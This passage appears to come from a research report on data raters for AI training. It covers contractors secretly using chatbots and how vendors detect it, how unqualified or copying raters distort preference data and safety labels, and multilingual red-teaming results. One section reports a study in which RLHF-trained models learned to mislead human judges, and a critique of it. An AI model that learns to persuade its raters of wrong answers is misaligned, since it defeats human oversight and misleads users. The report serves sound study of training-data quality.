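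Two of the three worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it removes people from a project as soon as it confirms they used AI on a task. The reply is consistent with what the contractors said. Neither side gave a number, and even a full list of the people removed would omit anyone who wasn't caught.

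New Scientist had published its own investigation that July. According to Benja's Albanian summary, *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (2026), it found that many of the people paid to train the most advanced models use chatbots for their tasks, against company rules. Infrapink, a forum user, quotes several passages from the investigation. In one, a worker called Alice (not her real name) feels "not in the slightest" guilty. She says "it's only the sloppiest of users that get caught", and she tells the chatbot to avoid its usual habits, such as too many em dashes.

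Another worker, "Bob", used AI illicitly on tasks for Outlier, Scale AI's platform, and was then promoted to a role catching others who did the same. He told New Scientist that management wavered between light tolerance and outright bans. People who talk to reporters about cheating are not a random sample, and Alice cannot know how many careful users lost their accounts. But their cases, and that of the retail expert who had Copilot and ChatGPT devise her requests, show that some raters get past a vendor's checks long enough to be paid and, in Bob's case, promoted.

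### What each method can detect

| Method | Evidence | How a rater can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial text detector | Caught 6 of 10 ChatGPT summaries (Veselovsky and colleagues) | Rewrite the text |
| Classifier trained on the same task | Sorted 97–99% of test texts correctly (same study) | Edit heavily or use a different model |
| Copy and paste records | With self-reports, flagged every answer that looked suspicious on manual inspection (Xu and Malkin) | Retype the answer |
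| Time taken | Contradictory | Wait before submitting |
| Human readers | 80% of the people they suspected were also on the paste or self-report list (same study) | Ask the model for plainer, shorter text |
| Screen captures | Few public figures | Use a phone or a second computer |
| Live work | Few public figures | Hide an earpiece or a second screen |

Short comments give a detector less evidence than long passages do. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) explains that existing tools were built for long texts, whereas survey answers, like raters' comments, are short, often fragmentary, and spread over many boxes. The paper's main finding is that patterns across all of a person's submissions can also reveal AI use. Eighty comments with the same structure are therefore much stronger evidence than one well-written sentence about fever.

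*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) describes another method, which doesn't need a trained classifier. The researchers put each survey question to language models several times, sometimes asking for a particular sentiment. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored each participant by the highest similarity between their answer and any of the model's. Four of the seven surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any high scores there had to be false alarms. A vendor with comments from before late 2022 could calibrate a detector in the same way, but few vendors will have comments that old on the same kind of task, and probably none will have medical ones in Swahili.

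Fast work may not be a reliable sign of AI use, though many people treat it as one. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 64% listed unusually fast work as a signal, and the reviewers in Cox's report look for it too. But the people whom Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. They may have been doing several jobs at once, or waiting for the chatbot and then editing its reply. Speed is still a useful sign of careless work, whether or not the rater used AI.

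Switching tabs is also a poor signal. Xu and Malkin could classify 79.9% of people correctly by flagging those who had left the survey page at least once per open-ended question. But only 46 of the 199 people in those groups were under suspicion, so flagging nobody would have classified 77% correctly.

Two odd attention-check questions worked better. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153. When asked for the shape of a red ball, suspected users mostly wrote "sphere" and the others "round" or "circle". These questions work only while cheats don't know about them, and they may wrongly flag honest people, such as a physicist who would like to dine with Turing.

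Vendors can watch more of a rater's computer than a survey researcher can. 虎嗅网 reports that Katya's job offer from Mercor required her to install monitoring software. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, Outlier workers describe constant monitoring through Hubstaff, a program that could take screenshots of the websites they visited. Bob's job was to look through such screenshots for chatbots. If a chatbot is on the screen for 20 seconds in each task and the software takes a screenshot once a minute, there is a one in three chance of capturing it in each task. Over ten tasks, the chance of capturing it at least once is about 98%, but the screenshots would not show a chatbot used on a separate phone.

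Taking one screenshot a minute produces 480 per person in an eight-hour day, far more than a supervisor can inspect by eye for a team of any size. A vendor that searches them with software has to decide what counts as evidence, because a doctor may have good reason to open a page about paracetamol.

Blocking copy and paste can also backfire. When Xu and Malkin blocked it for another 51 people on MTurk, 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Keystroke records were missing in 14% of cases, perhaps because participants had disabled the script. At least 27.5% still seemed to have used a model. The block probably reduced AI use, but it also removed the best evidence of it and didn't improve the answers.

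Live work avoids most of these difficulties. The vendor asks a rater to share their screen on a video call, do several ordinary comparisons and explain each choice aloud. It then checks the results against the rater's unsupervised work. Suppose a rater gets 19 of 20 gold questions right at home and 12 of 20 on the call. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the rater were equally accurate in both settings. Nerves could explain some of it, so a sensible vendor would repeat the session before drawing a conclusion. Supervising every rater for an hour is expensive, but the vendor could reserve these sessions for a random sample and for raters flagged by cheaper checks.

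### Accusing the wrong person

One document Cox obtained tells reviewers of other contractors' work not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable". Reviewers also mustn't use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation. They are told to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", with clues including repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, and very fast work.

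This caution is justified. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use a model, and a reviewer correctly accuses 80% of them but also accuses 5% of the honest raters. That makes 80 correct accusations and 45 false ones, so 36% of the accused raters are honest. If the vendor acts only when a second, independent check with the same error rates also flags the rater, it still catches 64 of the model users but accuses only about two honest raters.

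Signals are usually related. A fluent, methodical writer may use em dashes, structure every comment the same way and work quickly, so one way of working can trigger three signals. People have also started to use words that chatbots favour, according to research that Xu and Malkin cite. Xu and Malkin's two readers agreed fairly well on which answers looked artificial, but they missed 11 of the people flagged by paste records or self-reports and suspected six people who had not been flagged. Most of those false suspicions involved people on Prolific, where few seem to have used a model.

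Reviewers also have orders not to tell raters why they suspect AI, because "it is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for". Alice's account shows that this is true, but the secrecy also keeps an honest rater from answering the charge, and someone who loses a job over "authenticity" may never learn that the problem was punctuation. A vendor could keep its clues secret and still offer a hearing by asking the rater to explain two or three recent judgments on a call. It would have to do this within days, because raters who make hundreds of comparisons won't remember individual ones a month later.

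Even correct detection doesn't show what kind of help a rater had. A doctor in Dar es Salaam may compare two Swahili answers herself, spot the overdose, write her reasons in Swahili and paste them into a translation program because the form requires English. Her paste record looks the same as that of someone who let a chatbot decide everything. Xu and Malkin counted any assistance with an answer as use because they couldn't tell the two apart. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 18% of the researchers who gave a view on acceptable uses named editing and grammar, while 12% thought crowd workers should never use a model.

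A vendor could avoid part of this problem by building a translator into its form and recording when raters use it. Anything pasted from outside would then be more suspicious.

Researchers have no settled practice for dealing with workers they suspect of using AI. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 39% rejected the work, 39% blocked the worker, 16% withheld pay and 30% did nothing. Only five had used an automated detector.

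### Why a copied choice leaves so little trace

Most of these methods depend on written text. A 100-word comment reflects dozens of small decisions about vocabulary and order, and a model tends to make them in recognisable ways. When a rater only clicks answer A or answer B, there is no text to analyse and nothing to paste, and the rater can avoid copying the question by photographing it with a phone.

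The vendor can still check how often someone's choices match a model's, but honest raters will often match it too. If a careful rater agrees with the model on a share m of comparisons and a copier agrees every time, then an unbroken run of matches becomes 100 times likelier for the copier than for the careful rater after

n = ln(100) / ln(1/m)

comparisons. If m is 80%, that takes 21 comparisons. If it is 95%, it takes 90. The calculation assumes that the vendor knows which model the copier uses. A copier who overrules the chatbot now and then will break the run and look much like a careful rater.

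Some buyers ask for a written reason with each choice, as NVIDIA did. This gives a detector text to analyze, but only 10 to 50 words at a time, and a rater can let the chatbot choose and then type a reason in their own words. In the drone survey, the people suspected of using a model may have done the reverse, using a chatbot for the written answers and clicking through the rest without reading. Only 67% of them correctly answered a multiple-choice question about what they had just been shown, compared with 91% of the others, although the current chatbots all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them. Whether a comment looks artificial is therefore poor evidence of whether a model made the choice beside it.

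Random clicking leaves no AI traces either. A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes choose at random, or deliberately pick the worst answer to sabotage the model. Ordinary gold questions should expose someone who does this often, but they won't expose someone who copies from a language model that answers them correctly.

To catch copiers, a vendor needs gold questions that current models get wrong. Suppose it has five comparisons in which honest doctors choose correctly 85% of the time, while copiers who follow a popular chatbot do so only 10% of the time. A rule that flags anyone who gets at least four wrong would catch about 92% of copiers and flag about 0.2% of honest doctors. That is far better than any of the text signals, and it works even when raters only click an answer and write nothing.

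However, such questions are hard to find, and, like stumpers, they carry a high risk of a wrong answer key. They also go out of date, because a new model may correctly answer a question that an earlier one got wrong. All the major providers released new models between Xu and Malkin's data collection in the summer of 2025 and the end of their analysis.

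## What do unqualified raters do to preference data?

A choice that a rater copies from a chatbot looks the same in the dataset as a guess or a careful judgment. The harm from bad records depends mostly on whether the mistakes are random and cancel out over many ratings, or systematic and lean the same way.

### Raters who guess

The Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts raters' choices from two answers' scores, also works in reverse. If a share P of the votes goes to answer A, the reward model learns this score gap:

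r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose qualified raters prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time. A reward model trained only on their choices learns a gap of ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39, between the two answers' scores. If 30% of the raters are unqualified and guess, the group prefers the better answer only 71% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5), and the gap shrinks to 0.90. The better answer still scores higher, and the buyer can measure the smaller gap with the same relative precision by collecting about twice as many ratings.

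Guessing can still do damage if raters guess about some qualities and not others. Someone who can't judge a dose can usually judge politeness. Suppose 75% of raters prefer a polite answer to a curt one, which gives politeness a gap of 1.10. If the scores add up, a curt answer with the right dose should score higher than a polite answer with the wrong one, because the gap for the dose is 1.39. But if guessing has reduced that gap to 0.90, the polite answer scores higher.

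### Raters who follow polish

In the paracetamol comparison, the correct answer was stiffly written and the dangerous one was fluent. Suppose that qualified raters prefer the correct answer only 65% of the time in comparisons like this, and that the 30% of raters who are unqualified judge by the writing and prefer it 10% of the time. The correct answer then gets 48.5% of the votes (0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.10), and the reward model learns a gap of −0.06, which means it scores the wrong answer slightly higher.

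Collecting more of these ratings makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With 100 ratings, the correct answer would win a majority by luck about a third of the time, but with 10,000 that falls to about 0.1%. In this example, the wrong answer takes the lead once about 27% of raters judge by polish, whereas raters who only guess could never put it ahead on their own.

A gap of 0.06 is small, but training can enlarge its effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this happens when raters favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. If a chatbot starts out giving the correct and the polished answer equally often, and the correct one scores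 0.06 lower, training reduces the correct answer's share to 48.5% at β = 1, 23% at β = 20 and 5% at β = 50.

Developers can also use a reward model to pick the best of several answers, in which case only the order of the scores matters. If half of a chatbot's answers are correct, but the wrong half are polished and always score slightly higher, picking the best of eight returns a correct answer only when all eight are correct, which happens on average once in 256 attempts.

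Shapira and colleagues also show that this amplification is weak when the model produces few wrong answers for training to favour, as when a chatbot already gives the right dose nearly every time. Rater errors should therefore matter most on questions the model still answers inconsistently, and buyers are more likely to order data for those questions.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers usually study bad ratings by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some records of an existing dataset. Swapping them in a random 20% of records is equivalent to having 40% of raters guess, because guessers are right half the time.

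In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with a dialogue dataset and a summary dataset. They trained reward models on the altered data and had each one choose the best of 20 answers from a small language model. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the chosen answer with the language model's ordinary one. The table shows how often the chosen answer won, so 50% would mean that the reward model didn't help.

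| Language model and data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

The Llama results fit the arithmetic well. Flipping one label in five lowered performance by only two or three points, and the reward model still helped even with the equivalent of 80% of raters guessing. For Qwen on dialogue, however, using the noisiest reward model gave worse results than using none.

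The same researchers also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO was more sensitive to noise. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama lost about 16 points on each dataset under DPO, compared with about 10 with a reward model.

Real mistakes probably depend on what the rater is reading, so in *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a formula to choose which labels to flip, based on features such as answer length. They trained a small model with DPO and tested how often it could identify the preferred answer in unaltered data. Its accuracy fell from 68% with no added flips to 59% with 20% of labels flipped and 52% with 40% flipped, where guessing would score 50%.

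On a second dataset, flipping 10% of the labels reduced the model's accuracy at recognising good answers only from 99% to 94%, but the share of its own answers that beat the starting model's fell from 87% to 34%. A developer that measured only accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

These flips are closer to what unqualified raters do, but a formula still chose them. Xu and colleagues didn't run the same test with random flips, so the experiment can't show how much worse content-dependent errors are than random ones. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA point out that GPT-4 made the preference labels in UltraFeedback, the popular dataset both groups used, so "noise" in those tests means disagreeing with GPT-4.

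There is less evidence about mistakes already present in real data. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted an existing dataset by how easily a model learned each preference. A reward model trained on easily learned records, in a set half the size of the full dataset, produced a better chatbot than one trained on all the data. This suggests that some of the original labels were harmful, but not that unqualified raters made them. The method could also discard good expert work, since a doctor's unpopular but correct choices may be hard for a model to learn.

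Papers often put the share of wrong labels in common preference datasets at 20% to 40%, including Wang, Liu and colleagues and *PORT* (2026). A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), gives 5% to 20% as the range for most real cases. Neither range measures how many raters are unqualified, because qualified raters also make careless mistakes.

### Training that allows for mistakes

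If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, it can correct for this during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains one such method, robust DPO. Training normally tries to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the recorded choices. If ε is the chance that any label is the wrong way round, then

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded order) − ε × loss(reversed order)] / (1 − 2ε)

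The subtraction removes the expected contribution of the flipped labels. At ε = 50% the formula divides by zero, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

This works if every label has the same chance of being wrong. The equivalent correction to a share of votes is

true share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the first example, 30% of raters guess, so ε is 15%, and the correction turns the observed 71% back into 80%. In the second, the same correction turns 48.5% into 47.9%, which widens the wrong answer's lead.

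Several other methods make the same assumption or depend on the majority being right. *PORT* describes label smoothing, which makes training less confident in every label, and wDPO, which limits the influence of unusual records. If most raters on a Swahili project choose the more polished answer, the unusual records will be the doctor's.

Wang, Liu and colleagues developed a correction that requires knowing only an upper limit on the error rate and allows the rate to differ between items. With 40% of labels flipped, it raised Llama's result on summaries from 69.1% to 77.5%. But the error rate must be below 50% on every item, and the polish example fails that condition because 51.5% of the votes are for the wrong answer.

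Newer methods try to identify wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each record its own weight. Chatbots trained this way with 10% to 30% of labels flipped beat chatbots trained by ordinary DPO on unflipped labels 53% to 55% of the time. Because the ordinary DPO chatbots' training data had no added errors, part of the gain probably comes from something other than undoing the flips, such as better handling of doubtful labels in the original data.

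Researchers disagree about how well a rival method, *PLC-DPO* (2026), finds wrong labels. Its developers report that, when 20% of labels were flipped, it gave the flipped labels an average 47% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for the others. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* measured where the finished model applied its corrections and found them spread evenly over good and bad labels. The two papers measured different things, so both could be accurate, but the second result suggests that a method can improve a chatbot without identifying the bad labels.

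Xu and colleagues go furthest in dropping the assumption that labelling errors are random. Their method learns which kinds of record tend to have flipped labels, and can reverse a label that seems more likely wrong than right. With 40% of labels flipped, its accuracy stayed at about 71%, while robust DPO's fell to 48%. However, the test favoured their method, because the researchers used length to plant the errors and the method looked for errors linked to length. Their proof that it finds the right pattern also assumes that the chatbot already predicts people's true preferences accurately.

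If raters consistently choose fluent answers, those answers may be better, or the raters may be unable to see what is wrong with them. The records fit both explanations equally well, so a developer needs outside evidence to choose between them, such as gold questions or comparisons by doctors whose qualifications it has confirmed.

### Experts compared with other people

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,034 medical comparisons from ordinary preference data in NVIDIA's dataset and on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers to their own questions. Three physicians rejudged each pair, and their choices matched the original ones only 60% to 64% of the time.

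The physicians also disagreed with each other. All three made the same choice on 55% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so on average, two of them agreed about 70% of the time (0.552 + 0.448 ÷ 3). That is only six to ten percentage points more often than they agreed with the original raters. Haste may explain some of their disagreement, because their work took less than five and a half minutes per pair in total, including at least two reviews of a scoring checklist.

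Lyu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. That is plausible, but a match rate doesn't show what kind of answer the original raters favored. Finding out would require checking whether the answers they preferred but the doctors didn't were, for example, longer or more reassuring.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers to compare pairs of short passages in the style of famous authors, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model. When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, the readers with graduate training strongly preferred the human writing, while the other readers chose the AI passage as better written in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the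 model.

The general readers barely agreed with each other about quality, with a kappa of only 0.08, but their votes leaned towards the AI passages. Their errors would therefore not cancel out, and a reward model can learn such a bias even when kappa is close to zero. For example, two independent raters who each pick the AI passage 57% of the time agree on only 51% of pairs.

Judgments of literary quality can't be checked against a correct answer, so the general readers weren't necessarily wrong, and a developer writing for a wide audience may want their opinion. The difference also depended on how the AI was trained. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, both groups usually preferred its writing, trained readers an estimated 58% of the time and the others 70%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. By majority vote, experts preferred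 the human writing in 83% of cases and lay judges in 44%, but the gap nearly closed once the model had trained on the author's books.

The experts in both of those studies had the training, but *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) relied on crowd workers to report their own expertise. Participants had to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who said they had expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't and 80.8% for a group of local students. The workers who claimed expertise may not have lied, since, according to the paper, Prolific's description of the category may not have made clear that it meant linguistics.

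Lay people also seem to struggle to judge professional advice. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's. The model's advice averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result. The paper suggests that readers may have mistaken complicated language for good advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated even inaccurate AI answers to medical questions about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

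Unqualified raters sometimes choose well. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to real questions about medicines. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert preferred the physicians' answers in 99%, 97% and 100% of 70 cases, respectively. They agreed much less about which answers contained factual errors. The beginner found errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%.

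When one answer is much better, a beginner can pick it without being able to say exactly what is wrong with the other. Experts should matter more when the answers are close, or when the worse one is better written, so a vendor can't judge its raters by easy comparisons alone.

### Length, lists and citations

Some of the clearest evidence that real raters reward polish comes from Anthropic-HH, a public human preference dataset. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used a statistical method to find the 100 records most likely to reflect a preference for length. In many of these, the rater chose an answer containing factual errors over a more accurate one. The researchers looked for the worst cases, and two of the four people who checked them also wrote the paper, so this shows that raters make such choices, but not how often.

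*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers often use to train reward models. An answer won 65.5% of the time when it alone used a list or similar formatting, and 54.4% of the time when it alone contained jargon. The paper attributes these choices to human raters, but NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues describe the dataset as a mixture of human and model labels, so some of these preferences may come from models.

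Bharadwaj and colleagues then rewrote answers to change mainly one feature at a time. Reward models trained on the dataset scored the formatted version higher in 89.5% of pairs. A reward model can turn a moderate preference among raters into a near-certain one. If it has learned even a small bonus for lists, it applies that bonus to every pair, so the answer with a list always scores higher when nothing else differs.

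The gap between people and models is wider for other features. Across all five features in the study, which also included flattery and vagueness, people were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated version, while a reward model was more likely to. Language models used as judges preferred flattering answers 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. An unqualified rater who doesn't favor flattery could therefore still bias the data toward it by asking a chatbot which answer to choose.

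Raters can also lean in different directions on different tasks, so a buyer can't assume that a correction for one project will suit the next. *Search Arena* (2025) studied users' choices between AI answers that cited web pages. In its statistical model, a citation that supported its claim added 0.29 to an answer's appeal, and an irrelevant one added 0.27. But Hou, Daumé and colleagues found in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) that people judging answers to scientific questions preferred fewer citations, from more varied sources.

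Removing a known bias can also have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier research in which two methods for reducing the effect of answer length lowered a reward model's overall accuracy. On questions where people preferred the longer answer, the model's failure rate more than doubled. Length is sometimes a sign of quality, as when a longer answer about liver damage includes warning signs that a shorter one omits.

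A bias in preference data can spread beyond the field where raters introduced it. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models trained on 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful medical advice also scored the harmful answer higher in 97% of legal pairs and 83% of financial ones. The training data was deliberately extreme, so a few careless ratings of dosage advice wouldn't have this effect. Chatbots trained directly on the same pairs changed much less.

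### Can training teach a model to fool its raters?

If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, a chatbot might learn to persuade them instead of being correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes for each program. After the models were trained, people accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often and wrong programs about 18 points more often, although the models had become hardly any more accurate.

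A later review of the code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), found that the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model was never given the story. The reviewers fixed these problems in one of the three setups and also switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate.

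The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, though the reviewers accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. But a reward model that can't see the story resembles a rater who doesn't know the safe dose, since both can judge only whether an answer sounds right. When the reviewers restored the missing-information problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall during training, so in that test uninformed feedback taught the model little but didn't teach it to give wrong answers.

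### When the preference is a language model's

A rater who copies a chatbot may be replacing a poor human judgment with a better one. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models and automatic measures often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human judgments can improve them further. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers took two datasets and reversed the human labels that differed from a model's, which made up 20% to 25% of the labels. Chatbots trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals.

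*Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) reports a similar result from a smaller test, which used 20 essays that a model and crowd workers had scored very differently for empathy. Three researchers, who didn't know the source of each score, preferred the model's in 18 cases. All three co-wrote the paper, and cases of extreme disagreement may include many careless human scores, so the result shouldn't be applied to crowd work in general.

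In medicine, models come close to experts but make different mistakes. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found substantial agreement between a DeepSeek model and medical experts on whether exam answers were correct, with a kappa of 0.65. Where they disagreed, the model tended to rely on how closely the wording matched a reference answer and often missed errors of context. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), strong models came close to individual physicians' level of agreement but rarely declined to judge an answer. When a doctor says that a question is outside her specialty, she gives the buyer useful information that would be lost if she copied a model's choice.

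Raters who copy a chatbot's answers can make preference data more accurate on average but less accurate on the comparisons the chatbot gets wrong. Suppose 30% of raters copy a chatbot that picks the correct answer in 80% of comparisons, and the other 70% prefer the correct answer 65% of the time. The correct answer gets 69.5% of all votes, up from 65% without the copiers. But in the fifth of comparisons that the chatbot gets wrong, every copier votes for the wrong answer and the correct one gets only 45.5%, so the reward model learns the chatbot's mistakes as human preferences.

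Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA make a similar point about UltraFeedback, which used GPT-4 as the rater. This gave better data than poorly controlled human ratings, but it limited the dataset's accuracy to GPT-4's own, which was 86% on a common test of reward models. GPT-4 also tended to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. Current models are much more accurate, so the limit is higher.

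Hidden copying can also distort the tests a developer uses to check its models. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people made more than 7,000 judgments, some after seeing a model's suggestion. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers scored the model against those labels, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a vendor's raters consult a chatbot, their labels could make that chatbot look far more reliable than it is.

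Disclosing the use of models avoids much of this problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) openly combines human and model judgments. It gives the models nearly the same guidelines as the human raters, along with up to eight worked examples, and lists the models it used. A developer that knows which labels came from a model can compare them with a doctor's labels, or remove them if the model turns out to have a blind spot. If raters secretly copied their choices from a model, the developer would first have to find the copied labels.

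## What do unqualified raters do to safety labels and red teaming?

A rater can get a safety label wrong by marking harmful text as safe (missed harm) or harmless text as harmful (over-flagging).

Developers use these labels to train filters, which are models that screen messages to a chatbot or its answers to users. If raters with weak Swahili mark veiled threats as safe, a filter trained on their labels will tend to let such threats through. If they flag every slang word they don't know, the filter will block teenagers' ordinary chat. These mistakes are systematic, so extra labels from the same raters won't cancel them out. Testing may not expose the mistakes either if the same raters label the test messages, because the test will count a correctly blocked threat as an error.

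Developers also use labels to calculate safety scores. If h is the true share of harmful answers, m the share of those that raters miss, and f the share of harmless answers that they flag, then

measured share = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's English answers and 15% of its Swahili answers are harmful. The English raters miss 10% of the harmful answers, the Swahili raters miss 40%, and both groups flag 2% of the harmless ones. The raters would then flag 10.8% of the English answers and 10.7% of the Swahili answers as harmful. The developer could publish these figures in good faith as evidence that the chatbot is equally safe in both languages.

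### A fed-up commuter in Singapore

"Jump down MRT track" is a common expression of frustration in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole (the MRT is the city's metro). *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters recognised the phrase as an idiom, while most automatic filters treated it as a serious case of self-harm. A rater from Manchester who doesn't know Singlish might well make the same mistake. Even a local rater would want to see the surrounding messages, because people occasionally mean it literally.

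Chua and colleagues built RabakBench, a test set of 1,341 Singlish texts with translations of each into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Six trained experts fluent in Singlish labelled 50 examples, which the researchers used to choose three language models. They then labelled the whole set by majority vote of those models. The models matched the experts' consensus fairly well, with kappas of 0.68 to 0.72. But an idiom that appears in 2% of texts has about a 36% chance of being absent from a sample of 50 (0.98^50), in which case the comparison wouldn't test whether the models understand it.

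RabakBench still exposes large failures. WildGuard, a widely used filter, scored an F1 of 79 on the Singlish texts but only 39 on the Malay and 2 on the Tamil. The labels are the same in every language, so labeling mistakes can't explain much of that gap.

### Native speakers who disagree, and who don't

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) relied much more on people for *SEA-SafeguardBench*, hiring 50 university students who between them spoke seven Southeast Asian languages. All the students had passed an English test to enter university, and the researchers checked ten trial samples from each by hand. The formal test covered English, so the evidence that a student could judge Burmese or Tamil well came from being a native speaker and from those ten samples.

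The students disagreed more about cultural topics than about general ones. For example, some thought it was safe to ask a chatbot to criticize Thailand's royal family, and others did not. People who knew little about Thailand might all have seen this as ordinary political comment and agreed with one another, so some of the disagreement probably reflects local knowledge.

Tasawong and colleagues added a third label, "sensitive", for such cases and for items without a clear majority. About half the prompts in one part of the dataset received it. Most filters can only label text as safe or harmful, so the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. A different rule would have produced different scores from the same human judgments.

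In *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset of ten African languages, all three raters gave the same safe-or-unsafe label to 98.8% of prompts on average. Each language had three native speakers as raters and a coordinator. The researchers recruited them through an African AI community and favoured people with a background in linguistics, annotation or translation. All the raters lived in the region where people speak their language, and each completed trial tasks that a coordinator reviewed.

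This figure overstates how easily they agreed. When agreement was low, the researchers told the raters and asked them to review their work, without identifying the disputed items. The prompts were also fairly easy to classify, because a language model had written each one to be either benign or highly dangerous. For example, one Swahili pair consists of a question about registering a charity and a request for a fake charity appeal.

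Raters can agree on labels even when the messages are unrealistic. The Wolof raters agreed on nearly every safety label, but they judged only about 85% of the scenarios plausible, compared with about 99% or more in the other languages. Some of the scenarios they doubted contained English-centric ideas, and others described things so rare that the raters hadn't heard of them.

Instructions for doubtful cases can also cause unqualified raters to make systematic errors. When Azime and colleagues asked models to apply their labelling guidelines, one version of the instructions ended with "When genuinely unsure, prefer UNSAFE". A rater with weak Swahili would need this rule much more often than a fluent one, and would label too much safe content as unsafe while following the instructions exactly.

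### A chatbot that doesn't understand the question

A model can look safe in a language because it doesn't understand what people ask. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave 400 harmful requests to six older models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language scored the replies, and a third person settled disagreements. The table gives results for four of the models.

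| Model | Harmful replies, English | Harmful replies, Yoruba | Requests understood, English | Requests understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 50% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 82% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 99% | 8% |

Each model gave about 120 replies in each language. In Yoruba, Qwen3 gave the fewest harmful replies, roughly one, but it understood only about ten requests. Its result is therefore almost no evidence of how it would behave if it understood the language. Some models repeated the request word for word or produced unrelated stock phrases, which a rater who couldn't read Yoruba might have mistaken for polite refusals.

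Even native speakers judged that GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English requests, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of them, so the raters may have counted many of its refusals as failures to understand. But Gemini refused 69% and scored 98% for understanding. The raters' kappas of 0.64 or higher wouldn't reveal such an inconsistency if both raters in a pair had made it.

### Automatic judges and native speakers

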